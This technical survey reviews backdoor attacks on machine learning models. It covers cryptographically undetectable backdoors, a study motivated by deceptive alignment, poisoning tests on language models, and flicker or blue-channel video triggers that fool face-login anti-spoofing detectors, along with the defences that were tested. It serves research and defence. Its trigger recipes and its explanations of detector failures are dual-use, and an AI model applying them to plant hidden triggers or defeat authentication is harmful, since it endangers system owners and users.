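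Honest vectors $g_i$ form a round cloud. The attacker's vectors lie in thin parallel layers, called "Gaussian pancakes", but a tester doesn't know the direction in which the layers are stacked. Detecting the layers is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers use such problems to build encryption meant to resist quantum computers. If these problems are as hard as expected, no efficient method, including spectral signatures, can detect the layers.

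The attacker in this construction runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A client who demands proof that the company trained the model correctly can therefore still receive a backdoored model, unless the client supplies the random numbers or has several parties generate them jointly.

The same paper gives a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. The weights vary slightly more along a secret direction that involves only a few inputs. Detecting such a direction is the sparse PCA problem, which researchers also believe to be hard.

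The Fourier backdoor has two weaknesses. The attacker adds the same $\omega$ to every input, so anyone who sees one input with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other to recover $\omega$ and use the backdoor. The backdoor also gives its owner little extra power. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that people without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples stronger than those the backdoor provides.

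### The consequence for certifying robustness

Suppose a training method always produces classifiers without adversarial examples, and an attacker has a white-box undetectable backdoor for it. The backdoored classifier has an adversarial example near every input, yet no efficient test can distinguish it from a robust classifier produced by the method. An efficient test that never certifies a vulnerable model would therefore have to reject nearly all the robust models too. The signature construction leads to the same conclusion for query-based tests of any training method.

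The argument applies to tests of a finished model. A client could still verify the training process, including its random numbers, or make the predictions more robust when using the model. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse one method of making predictions more robust, averaging the model's outputs over several copies of the input, each with random noise added. This neutralises triggers much smaller than the noise. But more noise makes the predictions less accurate, and an attacker who knows the noise level can design the backdoor to use a larger trigger.

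### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to remove backdoors from a model without knowing whether it has any, using a technique from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs.

Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute 7 + 5, the user picks a random number, such as 30, and runs the program on 7 + 30 and 5 − 30. It returns 37 and 75, and the user then runs it on 37 + 75, which gives 12. All three answers are correct about 61% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely, even if the program always fails on 7 + 5.

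The same approach works for a model that should predict a nearly linear function. To get a safe prediction for a suspicious input $x^*$, the defender picks two other points on a line through $x^*$, chosen so that each on its own looks like a random input. The attacker can corrupt only a small share of inputs without lowering the model's accuracy, so the predictions at both points are probably sound. If the model predicts 4 at a distance of 3 from $x^*$ and 6 at a distance of 5 in the same direction, the line through these values gives 1 at $x^*$. The defender repeats this and takes the median. Averaging predictions over noisy copies of $x^*$ would be less safe, because an attacker could corrupt the whole neighbourhood of one chosen input.

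This defence needs no new labelled data and assumes nothing about the model except its accuracy, which the defender can measure. But it makes a strong assumption about the correct labels, and errors grow when the defender extends the line to $x^*$. The basic theorem requires the model's typical error to be $20n$ times smaller than the error bound the defence guarantees, where $n$ is the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 image, this factor is more than 61,000.

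The paper extends the method to polynomials and shows how to rebuild an entire clean model when the correct labels depend mainly on a few simple patterns, as in a shallow decision tree. Recognising a dog in a photograph is unlikely to fit any of these cases. The team calls its results preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real models.

### When a defender can recognise a trigger

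Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who must decide whether one particular input triggers a backdoor. They describe the problem as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ from a known class.
2. A random draw from that distribution determines the trigger $x^*$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ at $x^*$, but on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
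4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$, and must say which.

The trigger has to be random, because an attacker who could choose it could make the original and backdoored cases look the same.

A defender with unlimited computing power can label $m$ random inputs with the function they received, learn a new function from these examples, and compare the two functions' answers on the suspicious input. A disagreement suggests a backdoor. The sample should contain none of the inputs the attacker changed, so $m$ must be well below $1/\varepsilon$. It must also be large enough to learn from. The learning error is at most about $d/m$, where $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Both conditions hold only if

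$$d \ll m \ll \frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

If $d$ is 1,000, the guarantee holds only when the backdoor affects far fewer than one ordinary input in 1,000. The team proves that no other strategy can do substantially better. A neural network's VC dimension tends to grow with its number of weights, so the guarantee for a large network covers only backdoors that affect extremely few ordinary inputs.

With limited computing power, the defender can still win whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class. Sometimes defence is easier than learning, as with decision trees, which classify an input by a series of yes-or-no questions. A random input has only about a one in a million chance of reaching a given endpoint 20 questions down. A backdoor that changes very few inputs must involve such a deep endpoint, so the defender only needs to count the questions.

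An efficient defender can do no better than guess for general circuits of practical size, assuming that indistinguishability obfuscation exists. This technique rewrites a program so that no efficient test can determine which of several equivalent programs it came from. Researchers don't yet know whether a defender can win for shallow circuits.

The team became interested in backdoors because of deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves cooperatively only when it detects signs of training. They note that the analogy is imperfect, because such a system would not have to use a randomly chosen trigger.

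### Extensions to deeper networks

Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, use obfuscation to hide a signature check from testers who have the weights. The company trains a network however it likes, converts it to a circuit, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back. The backdoor is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable, a combination the 2022 paper had left as an open problem. But undetectable here means hard to distinguish from an honest model that has also been obfuscated. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that companies have reason to obfuscate their models to protect trade secrets and private training data, though a buyer could refuse any model that isn't an ordinary network. They also call their constructions purely theoretical.

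Bogdanov and colleagues work with deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix $A$ that compresses the input. The attacker picks a secret vector $z$ of 1s and −1s and draws $A$ so that $Az$ is almost zero. Then

$$A(x + z) = Ax + Az \approx Ax$$

so the network gives nearly the same output for $x$ and $x + z$. Here the attacker cannot choose a label, only create a different input that the network treats like the original. In tests with 100 inputs and one layer, the planted vector produced an output of about $10^{-10}$, while the best result of three other search methods was between 0.03 and 0.13.

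If the first layer compresses $n$ values to $m$, even a tester with unlimited computing power has an advantage of at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$ in detecting this backdoor. The team's demonstration on small pictures of clothing compresses 784 values to 256, which gives 0.57 before constants, so the theorem's guarantee is weak at that size. The later layers must not compress their inputs much in any direction, which rules out an ordinary ten-class classifier. The demonstration network instead produces a list of features for another program to classify.

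*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* attacks networks closer to those people use. Its attack adds a faint signal along secret sparse directions to weights in the final layers of a pre-trained image classifier, then covers the signal with random noise. If sparse PCA is computationally hard, no efficient test can reliably distinguish the backdoored classifier from the same classifier with only the noise added. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 99.5% for a small convolutional network, 93.5% for ResNet-18 and 99.6% for a vision transformer. The detectors Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and Unicorn had an average advantage of 0.12 across all the datasets, where 0 means guessing.

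The proof compares the backdoored model with a noisy model rather than an ordinarily trained one. The paper argues that a fair detector must accept the noisy model because that model gives the same answers as the original. But clean accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points in the experiments, and a buyer who knew what accuracy to expect might notice the larger drops.

Other recent work applies these ideas to image classifiers. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) uses the signature construction and considers its value for proving who owns a model. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) targets modern classifiers, and Bogdanov and colleagues say its evidence that the backdoor survives defences is empirical.

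| Construction | Models covered | What the tester can use | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | Any | Queries | Secure signatures exist |
| Random Fourier features | One hidden layer, random and fixed | Weights and training data | Lattice problems are hard |
| Random ReLU units | One hidden layer, random and fixed | Weights and training data | Sparse PCA is hard |
| Obfuscated network | Any network, if honest ones are also obfuscated | Weights | Indistinguishability obfuscation exists |
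| Compressing first layer | Deep networks, with limits on every layer | Weights and unlimited computing power | None for hiding the backdoor; lattice problems for keeping others from using it |
| Noisy pre-trained weights | Image classifiers with fully connected final layers | Weights | Sparse PCA is hard |

### The gap between the theorems and trained networks

The signature theorem covers any image or video network, but it only guarantees that a backdoor is hard to detect by querying the model, and anyone who downloads a model also has its weights. The white-box theorems from 2022 depend on random weights that training never changes. Ordinary image and video networks train all their layers, and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor planted in the random starting weights would survive that training.

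A signature is also a fragile trigger for a photograph or video. Changing one bit normally makes the signature invalid, so compression or resizing would probably destroy it. The 2022 paper suggests that error-correcting codes could make the trigger less fragile.

The attacks in earlier sections have no comparable guarantee. For attackers who can only poison data, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a theorem that favours the defender. Such an attacker relies on the victim's training program to learn which inputs carry the trigger. A defender with as many labelled examples, both triggered and clean, can run the same program and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, as checking a signature would be, the attacker cannot install it by poisoning.

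Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together when the secret was a single position in the text, but both stayed at chance when the secret made the rule as hard to learn as a lattice problem.

The theorem helps only a defender who has labelled examples of triggered inputs, and most victims have none. It also assumes the training examples come from the same distribution as the inputs used in the attack. This assumption holds for BadNets but not for Narcissus or Adaptive-Blend, which use stronger triggers at test time than in training.

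## Video triggers made of light and colour that survive re-recording

When a model gets its input from a camera instead of a file, the attacker has to show the trigger to the camera, perhaps on a screen. The screen and the lens change almost every pixel value, which would destroy a digital signature or text hidden in the pixels' least significant bits.

Bhalerao, Kallas and colleagues (2019), in *Luminance-based video backdoor attack against anti-spoofing rebroadcast detection*, designed a trigger for this situation. Their target is the rebroadcast detector in a face-recognition login, a two-class network that runs first and decides whether the camera is filming a live person or a replayed video. It is meant to stop an impostor from getting in by holding up a phone that plays a video of an authorised user. The attacker wants the detector to classify a replayed video as live whenever it carries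 the trigger. A patch would be a poor choice because it shifts when the impostor's hand moves, and a reviewer might notice the same pattern in frame after frame.

### A flicker in brightness

The trigger makes the whole picture slightly darker and brighter in a regular rhythm. If $x_j$ is frame $j$ of the original video, the altered frame is

$$x'_j = m_j\,x_j, \qquad m_j = 1 - \Delta + \Delta \sin\left(\frac{2\pi\omega j}{F}\right)$$

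Here $F$ is the number of frames per second, $\omega$ is the number of cycles per second and $\Delta$ is the strength. The factor $m_j$ varies between $1 - 2\Delta$ and 1, so at $\Delta = 0.05$ a pixel with value 200 varies between 180 and 200. Three of the four authors had also designed SIG, whose sine wave runs across the columns of a still image. They took the idea of varying each frame's average brightness from video watermarking, where such signals had survived someone filming the screen.

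Every pixel in a frame is multiplied by the same factor, so it doesn't matter where a pixel ends up when the impostor tilts the phone or the system crops the face. Rotating and resizing also blend neighbouring pixels, but this preserves the factor too. If the factor is 0.9, two neighbours with values of 100 and 200 become 90 and 180. A new pixel halfway between them gets 135, which is 0.9 times the 150 it would have had without the trigger.

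Screens and cameras also apply gamma correction, which raises each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to some power $\gamma$. Since

$$(m_j x_j)^\gamma = m_j^\gamma\, x_j^\gamma$$

all pixels in the frame still share one factor. With $\gamma = 2$, a factor of 0.9 becomes 0.81 and the flicker gets stronger. With $\gamma = 0.5$, it becomes about 0.95 and the flicker gets weaker. The rhythm is the same in both cases.

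White balance adjusts red, green and blue relative to one another so that grey objects look grey. The trigger scales all three colours equally, so a correction based on their proportions doesn't counteract it. A camera that readjusts its exposure during the video is a greater threat to the trigger, because brightening the dark frames reduces the flicker. The experiments did not include such a camera.

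### Results with and without relabelling

Bhalerao and colleagues used Replay-Attack, a collection of 1,300 short videos of 50 people. Each input to their detector showed the face in 12 frames, taken from every other frame of video at 24 frames per second, so it covered about one second. A flicker of one cycle per second therefore completes a full cycle within an input, wherever the input starts. Without a backdoor, the detector misclassified 1.2% of live inputs and 3.5% of replayed ones.

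In the dirty-label version, the attacker adds the flicker to some replayed videos and labels them "live". Poisoning 3% of the replayed examples was enough for a successful attack, especially when the flicker was stronger at test time than in training. With 10% poisoned, the attack worked even at a training strength of 0.025, which darkens the picture by at most 5%.

Faster flicker was generally more effective, and the attack success rate was 100% at four to six cycles per second. But that experiment used a strength of 0.2, which dropped the brightness to 60% in every cycle, and a viewer would probably notice that. Very strong flicker also sometimes fooled a detector without a backdoor by distorting the video, so not all of the success at high strengths is due to poisoning.

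Bhalerao and colleagues tested whether the trigger survives re-recording by simulating the distortions in software; they did not film a screen. Rotations of up to 15 degrees, zooms of up to 20% and slight shearing did not affect the success rate. Gamma correction lowered it slightly, and white balance raised it slightly because stretching the contrast also strengthened the flicker. When they presented the work, they listed a physical attack as a future project. One possibility they mention in the paper is to change the room lighting while a user enrols or logs in.

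The clean-label version, which adds the flicker only to live videos, was much weaker. It had no clear effect until at least 20% of the live class was poisoned. Poisoning half of the class gave a success rate just above 50%, with a flicker strength of 0.15 at test time. Making the flicker faster than one cycle per second no longer helped.

### Moving the flicker into the blue channel

Guo, Tondi and Barni got better results with correct labels in *A temporal chrominance trigger for clean-label backdoor attack against anti-spoof rebroadcast detection* (2022). In their scenario, a company trains its own detector on videos from an outside supplier, after removing any with wrong labels. The supplier is the attacker and can alter some of the live videos.

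People are less sensitive to blue light than to red or green, so Guo and colleagues changed only the blue values. They multiplied the blue channel of frame $j$ by

$$1 - \Delta + \Delta\cos\left(\frac{2\pi(j-1)}{T}\right)$$

where $T$ is the length of a cycle in frames. With the training settings, $T = 2$ and $\Delta = 0.07$, the factor alternates between 1 and 0.86. A blue value of 100 becomes 100, 86, 100, 86 and so on. They judged this flicker to be imperceptible, and found that a cycle of two frames was harder to see than one of eight.

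To choose which videos to poison, the attacker trains a stand-in detector on the data and picks the live videos that it rates least likely to be live. Turner and colleagues altered images to make them harder to classify, so that the network would rely on the trigger. This method instead finds videos that are already hard to classify. The attacker must be able to see all or most of the training set, including videos they cannot change. A variant also applies Turner's adversarial changes to the chosen videos.

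In the main experiment, Guo and colleagues trained a detector on 410 live and 1,200 replayed videos from Replay-Attack and tested it on 1,600 replayed videos of other people. The table gives attack success rates at a test strength of 0.2.

| Share of live class poisoned | Random videos | Hard videos | Hard videos with adversarial changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.83% | 4.36% | 5.19% |
| 20% | 4.56% | 44.08% | 22.75% |
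| 30% | 4.50% | 78.50% | 98.45% |
| 40% | 5.59% | 97.78% | 98.24% |
| 50% | 22.85% | 99.89% | 97.76% |

Choosing hard videos made a large difference, but the attack still needed many poisoned videos. Thirty per cent of the live class is 123 videos, or about 8% of the whole set. Poisoning that many lowered clean accuracy from about 99% to 97.63% with hard videos alone and to 96.66% with the adversarial changes. A stronger flicker at test time also helped. With the flicker kept at its training strength of 0.07, the success rates at 30% poisoning were only 52.37% and 63.38%, though an impostor facing an unattended camera has little reason to keep it that faint.

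After a face gets past the detector, the system must still recognise it as that of an authorised user. A separate face recogniser identified every triggered face correctly despite the flicker, even at a strength of 0.3, where the blue values drop to 40% in every other frame.

The detector in these tests extracts features from each frame separately and then processes them in sequence. The attack worked better on I3D, whose filters cover several frames at once. With 30% of the live class poisoned, using hard videos gave a success rate of 92.10% at a test strength of only 0.07. Using random videos gave 14.41% at this strength and 79% at 0.2. But clean accuracy dropped further, from 99% to 94.49% with hard videos. On MSU-MFSD, a smaller collection with 165 live and 485 replayed training videos, the original type of detector was harder to attack. At a test strength of 0.2, poisoning 30% of the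 live class gave a success rate of 82.26% with hard videos and 48.73% with random ones.

### Possible defences against the blue flicker

Guo and colleagues did not test any backdoor defences. The standard version of Neural Cleanse could not flag this backdoor, whatever trigger it reconstructed, because the model has only two classes. Neural Cleanse compares the size of each class's candidate trigger with the median size. With two classes, the median is halfway between the two sizes, so both are equally far from it and the anomaly index is always $1/1.4826$, or about 0.67, which is below the threshold of 2.

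As a simpler and possibly better check, a defender could plot the average blue value of each frame and look for a regular alternation, since a live face in steady light shouldn't lose 14% of its blue in every other frame. Averaging each pair of neighbouring frames before classification would also remove most of the flicker, because every pair would have the same average blue factor of 0.93.

A camera could do this averaging by accident, because in a real attack it is not synchronised with the screen. If a long exposure catches equal parts of two successive frames, the flicker disappears. The 2022 experiments avoided this problem by adding the trigger directly to the video files. A detector that takes every other frame, like the one from 2019, would also miss the flicker, because all the frames it receives have the same factor. If the camera recalculates white balance for every frame, it can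 also cancel a change in blue, though not a change in overall brightness. A slower cycle would avoid the first two problems but would be easier for people to see. So although the blue flicker is a stronger attack than the brightness flicker on edited files, it may be less likely to survive re-recording.

### A printed trigger for object trackers

In *Few-Shot Backdoor Attacks on Visual Object Tracking*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2022) did film their trigger. The user of a visual tracker marks an object in the first frame of a video, and the tracker draws a box around it in each later frame. In this supply-chain attack, the attacker wants the tracker to lose any object that carries the trigger.

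The trackers in the study keep a picture of the object from the first frame as a template. One network computes features for the template and for the region of each new frame where the object might be, and the tracker looks for the best match. Li and colleagues first tried an attack similar to BadNets, adding a trigger to some training frames and reversing the labels that indicate which boxes contain the object. This had almost no effect on SiamFC++, the newest of the three trackers, because the features of triggered and clean frames stayed close together.

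Their main attack pushes these features apart. If $b$ is the network that computes features, $z$ the template, $x$ the search region, and $\tilde{z}$ and $\tilde{x}$ the same images with the trigger, training tries to increase

$$\|b(x) - b(\tilde{x})\|_1 + \|b(z) - b(\tilde{z})\|_1$$

It alternates this with ordinary training on clean frames so that the tracker still works without the trigger. Tan and Shokri did the opposite to hide poisoned images, but the victim of this attack never receives the training images.

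Because the tracker normally keeps the same template for the whole video, a trigger in the first frame can spoil every later comparison. The researchers used a black-and-white square that covered 1% of the search area. On OTB100, a standard set of 100 videos, they measured precision, which reflects how accurately a tracker locates the centre of the object. On clean videos, precision was 84.01% for the backdoored SiamFC++ and 84.38% for a normal tracker. With the square in the first frame only, it fell to 25.52% for the backdoored tracker and 80.89% for the normal one. With the square in the first 10% of frames, the backdoored tracker's precision fell to 16.30%. The backdoor was less well hidden in another tracker, SiamRPN++, where it lowered precision on clean videos from 84.37% to 78.85%.

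For the physical test, the team printed the square, attached it to an iPad and to a person, and filmed each with a smartphone. The backdoored tracker drew boxes that were much too small in both videos, and by the end of the iPad video it was following the wrong object. The trigger can therefore survive printing and filming, but two examples are too few to estimate a success rate.

Li and colleagues tried to counter the backdoor by varying the hue, contrast, brightness and saturation of incoming frames, but the tracker's precision stayed below 40% when the trigger was in the first frame. Fine-tuning on clean samples helped more, but a gap of over 40 percentage points remained between clean and triggered videos.

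### Coloured light in PALETTE

*Palette* (Gong, Fang and colleagues, 2024) applied physical triggers to video recognition. A survey, *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), explains that the trigger consists of shifts in red, green and blue values that resemble natural light. The attacker therefore doesn't need to edit the video file.

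If the trigger is light that changes over time, the camera may start recording at any point in the sequence, so the trigger in the clip may not line up with the one from training. PALETTE uses what the survey calls "rolling operations" to make the backdoored model tolerate such mismatches. Wen and colleagues report that PALETTE outperformed earlier video backdoors, but give no success rates.

They also call PALETTE the first physically realisable backdoor attack framework for video. Li and colleagues had filmed a working trigger for tracking two years earlier, so the description can be true only for video recognition.

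### Which video backdoor came first

Li and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they knew of only one earlier backdoor attack on video models, by Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models*. But Bhalerao and colleagues had already described the brightness flicker in a manuscript dated August 2019, which they presented at a workshop that year. They described their attack as the first backdoor attack on a detector of this kind and the first to involve video signals. An earlier attack had targeted self-driving cars, but they point out that its trigger did not depend on the order of the frames.

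The 2019 attack, however, targeted a rebroadcast detector that only had to classify video as "live" or "replayed". Bhalerao and colleagues left open whether their method would work on a video classifier with many classes.

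## Correctly labelled poisoned videos

It is hard to backdoor a video classifier with many classes without changing the labels. In *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues tried the label-consistent attack, which makes images of the target class harder to classify and then adds a patch. It succeeded 78.2% of the time on the small images of CIFAR-10 but only 1.1% of the time on the videos of UCF-101. They then designed a trigger that raised the success rate on UCF-101 to 82.2%. However, their attack requires a great deal of knowledge about the victim, and one standard defence detected nearly all the poisoned videos.

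### Four conditions that make the attack harder

Zhao and colleagues list four conditions under which they expect image attacks to fail:

- The input has an extra dimension, as video does.
- The frames have a high resolution.
- The dataset has many classes with few examples in each.
- The poisoned examples keep their correct labels.

The label-consistent attack was tested on five datasets. Each test poisoned 30% of the target class and used a patch that covered 1% of the picture. VOC2012 is a collection of photographs of everyday objects. VOC2012-10 and UCF-10 each contain ten classes drawn at random from the larger collections.

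| Dataset | Input | Classes | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Images, 32 by 32 pixels | 10 | 78.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Images, 32 by 32 pixels | 100 | 43.7% |
| VOC2012-10 | Images, 224 by 224 pixels | 10 | 25.2% |
| UCF-10 | Videos, 224 by 224 pixels | 10 | 47.2% |
| UCF-101 | Videos, 224 by 224 pixels | 101 | 1.1% |

The number of classes has the clearest effect. Going from 10 classes to about 100 reduced the attack's success rate by 34.5 percentage points on small images and 46.1 points on video. The attacker altered roughly 30 videos in both video experiments, which was about 3% of the whole set with ten classes but 0.3% with 101. The videos in a class are also less varied than their number suggests. Each class consists of 25 groups of four to seven clips, and the clips in a group can share a background or actors (Soomro, Zamir and Shah, 2012, *UCF101*). A network may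 therefore recognise a poisoned video by its scenery and rely little on the trigger.

The evidence on resolution is weaker. The success rate was 53 points lower on VOC2012-10 than on CIFAR-10, but VOC2012 also has fewer images per class (around 400, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10).

In the table, the attack did better on ten classes of video than on ten classes of photographs at the same resolution, so the results don't support the idea that the extra time dimension is itself an obstacle. They don't show that video is easier to attack either, because the two experiments used different networks and different pictures.

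The table doesn't show how much correct labels affect success rates, because all five experiments used them. Later evidence suggests that the effect is large. Hammoud, Liu and colleagues (2023) put ordinary image triggers on relabelled UCF-101 videos in *Look, Listen, and Attack* and measured success rates above 99%. But they also poisoned 10% of the whole set, more than 30 times the share in Zhao's experiment, so the labels may not explain all of the difference in success rates.

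### A patch optimised on a clean model

The label-consistent attack uses an arbitrary patch, which the network doesn't associate with any class before training. Zhao and colleagues replaced it with a patch that the network already responds to much as it does to the target class. They call it a universal adversarial trigger, "universal" because the same patch has to work on every video.

The attacker first trains a clean model on the victim's data. If $x$ is a video, $t$ the patch and $m$ a mask that equals 1 inside the patch area and 0 elsewhere, the patched video is

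$$\tilde{x} = (1 - m)\,x + m\,t$$

The attacker then looks for the patch that minimises

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{M} \ln h_y(\tilde{x}_i)$$

where $h_y$ is the probability that the clean model gives to the target class $y$, and the sum covers the $M$ training videos from all other classes. (This leaves out a constant factor that doesn't affect the result.) If the patch raises the target's probability for one video from 0.01 to 0.5, that video's term falls from 4.6 to 0.7.

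Neural Cleanse solves nearly the same problem to search for a trigger in a suspect model. This attacker instead runs the search on a clean model and fixes the size and position of the patch in advance. The resulting patch is a small square of coloured noise in the bottom right corner, with a different pattern in each frame.

The attacker also weakens the original content of the videos to be poisoned, changing pixel values by at most 16. Zhao and colleagues tested two ways to do this. The change they call targeted increases the clean model's loss on the video's own class, as in the label-consistent attack, and often makes the model confident in another class. A uniform change pushes the model towards giving every class the same probability (about 1% each on UCF-101), so that the video has no strong features of any class.

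The attacker adds the patch to the altered videos, leaves their labels unchanged and returns them to the training set. At test time the attacker adds only the patch.

### What each part contributes

The team combined three kinds of patch with the two kinds of change to find out which part of the attack matters. The victim's model was I3D, the patch measured 20 by 20 pixels, and the attacker poisoned 30% of one class. The table gives attack success rates.

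| Patch | Dataset | No further change | Targeted change | Uniform change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | UCF-101 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random in each frame | UCF-101 | 2.2% | 0.0% | 1.7% |
| Optimised | UCF-101 | 61.1% | 82.2% | 76.9% |
| Fixed | HMDB-51 | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| Random in each frame | HMDB-51 | 0.0% | 4.1% | 0.0% |
| Optimised | HMDB-51 | 69.2% | 81.0% | 81.7% |

The attack's success depends mostly on the optimised patch. Weakening the content adds 12 to 21 percentage points to the success rate with this patch but has almost no effect with the others. The random patch also flickers from frame to frame, so flicker alone does not explain the result.

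The attack works for more than one target class. Across ten UCF-101 classes, each used as the target, its success rate ranged from 70.2% for horse racing to 91.3% for playing the dhol, a South Asian drum. The label-consistent attack's success rate never exceeded 3.8%.

Larger patches were more effective. The success rate was 61.2% with a 16 by 16 pixel patch and 93.7% with a 28 by 28 pixel patch. The paper states that the smaller patch covers 0.005% of the image, but it covers 256 of 50,176 pixels, or about 0.5%. The authors seem to have put a percent sign after a fraction, as they did on the charts whose success axis is labelled "%" but runs from 0 to 1.

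Zhao and colleagues' method also did better than the label-consistent attack on photographs, using a patch of 30 by 30 pixels on the full 20-class VOC2012 collection. The optimised patch therefore helps with high resolution and scarce examples as well as with video.

### How much of the success comes from poisoning?

A patch that pushes a clean model towards the target class can fool some models without any poisoning, in which case it is an ordinary adversarial example. Trying the patch on a model trained only on clean data would measure this, but the paper's text gives no success rate for such a test.

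Experiments with images suggest that the effect can be large. In *Enhancing Clean Label Backdoor Attack with Two-phase Specific Triggers* (2022), optimised triggers succeeded up to 45.65% of the time on a clean model and up to 98.98% of the time on a poisoned one. An attacker could therefore achieve nearly half of the best success rate without altering the training data.

In Zhao's experiments, the success rate depended strongly on how much of the target class was poisoned, so the attack's success can't have been due to the patch alone. The rate was above 60% when the attacker poisoned between 20% and 70% of the class. It fell steeply outside this range and was close to zero when the attacker poisoned the whole class.

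That last result is surprising, because more poison usually makes a backdoor stronger. When Turner's team poisoned an entire class of images, the network relied completely on the patch. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the way they made their trigger explains the difference. Their patch imitates the features by which a clean model recognises the target class. If hardly any clean videos of the class remained, the victim's model would never learn those features and would rely on something more conspicuous.

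They did not test this explanation or identify the conspicuous feature. One candidate is the change that weakens the content. If every training video of the class carries this change, the network can learn to recognise the class by it, and a test video with only the patch would lack that feature. A simple test would be to poison the whole class with the patch alone.

Another of the paper's figures is hard to reconcile with this pattern. Zhao and colleagues report a 68.1% success rate with "0.001%" of the entire dataset poisoned, which would be about an eighth of one video, since UCF-101 has 13,320 videos. If 0.001 is again a fraction rather than a percentage, the share is 0.1%, or roughly ten of the 9,500 training videos. But ten videos are only a tenth of the target class, below the range in which the attack supposedly works well. Either the success rate declines less steeply at low poisoning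 rates than the paper describes, or this result comes from a different set-up.

### Cropping and other random changes in training

Random cropping and similar changes to the training videos can move or remove the patch. When Zhao and colleagues made such changes while training I3D on UCF-101, the attack's success rate fell from 82.2% to 56.3%.

They argue that an attacker can make up for this by poisoning more videos. Their results make that doubtful, because 30% of the class was the best rate they found without these random changes, though the best rate with them could be different. A larger patch might help more, but it would be easier to see.

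### Models that also look at movement

Some video classifiers average the predictions of two networks. One receives the colour frames, and the other receives optical flow, an estimate of how far and in which direction each part of the picture moves between frames.

Zhao and colleagues added the patch to the colour frames, then computed the optical flow from the patched video. They used a 20-by-20-pixel patch and poisoned 70% of the target class, so these results are not directly comparable with the 82.2% at a poisoning rate of 30%.

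| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Colour frames only | 68.5% |
| Optical flow only | 15.2% |
| Both, averaged | 54.7% |

The attacker had optimised the patch for colour values, and most of its effect disappeared when the flow algorithm turned those values into movements. Averaging the two networks' probabilities gave much less protection than the flow network on its own, because a high probability for the wrong class from one network can outweigh a lower probability for the true class from the other. Suppose the colour network gives the target class a probability of 0.95, and the flow network gives the true class 0.6 and the target class 0.05. The averages are 0.5 for the target class and at most 0.325 for the true class, so the attack succeeds.

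A defender could look for videos on which the two networks disagree strongly, but this would also flag some clean videos, since the networks make different mistakes. An attacker who knew that the victim used optical flow could try to optimise a patch for both networks. The paper tests neither the defence nor the attack.

### How well the attack hides

A reviewer who checks only whether each label matches the action in the video will miss the attack. The patch is visible, however, as a square of changing noise in the corner. At 20 by 20 pixels, it covers 0.8% of the frame. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a larger patch is more conspicuous, but they did not ask people to look for one.

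They also report no obvious drop in accuracy on clean videos, and in some cases a slight rise. But with 101 classes of similar size, a model that misclassified every clean video of the target class would lose only about one percentage point of average accuracy.

Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor in the I3D model, giving it an anomaly index below the threshold of 2. The method can work on video, since Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Temporal-Distributed Backdoor Attack Against Video Based Action Recognition*, measured an index of 134.1 for an ordinary patch on relabelled UCF-101 videos. Neural Cleanse probably failed here because the trigger was optimised. It looks for a class that videos can be pushed into with an unusually small change, but the attacker found this patch by searching a clean model, and similar patches presumably exist for the other classes, so the target class doesn't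 stand out. Zhao and colleagues give a related explanation, that the triggers Neural Cleanse reconstructs affect the model's features in much the same way as the real one.

Spectral signatures did far better. The target class contained 71 clean and 30 poisoned videos, and the defence removed 30 videos in each test.

| How the attacker altered the videos | Poisoned videos removed | Clean videos removed |
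|---|---|---|
| Patch and weakened content | 28 of 30 | 2 of 71 |
| Patch only | 29 of 30 | 1 of 71 |
| Weakened content only | 12 of 30 | 18 of 71 |

The defence relies on the patch to detect the poisoned videos. When the content was weakened but no patch was added, it did little better than choosing 30 videos at random, which would include about nine poisoned ones. The patch strongly influences the model's features, which makes the attack effective but also separates the poisoned videos from the clean ones. The large amount of poison also helps the defender, because with 30% of the class poisoned, the method's guarantee requires a separation of only about 4.5 standard deviations.

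Zhao and colleagues reply that the attack can still succeed more than 40% of the time with less than 1% of the data poisoned. We can infer little from this about the two videos that escaped the filter. The whole target class is only about 1% of UCF-101, so "less than 1% of the data" includes their main experiment, with all 30 poisoned videos in place. They don't report the relevant test, which would be to retrain the model on the filtered videos and measure the attack again.

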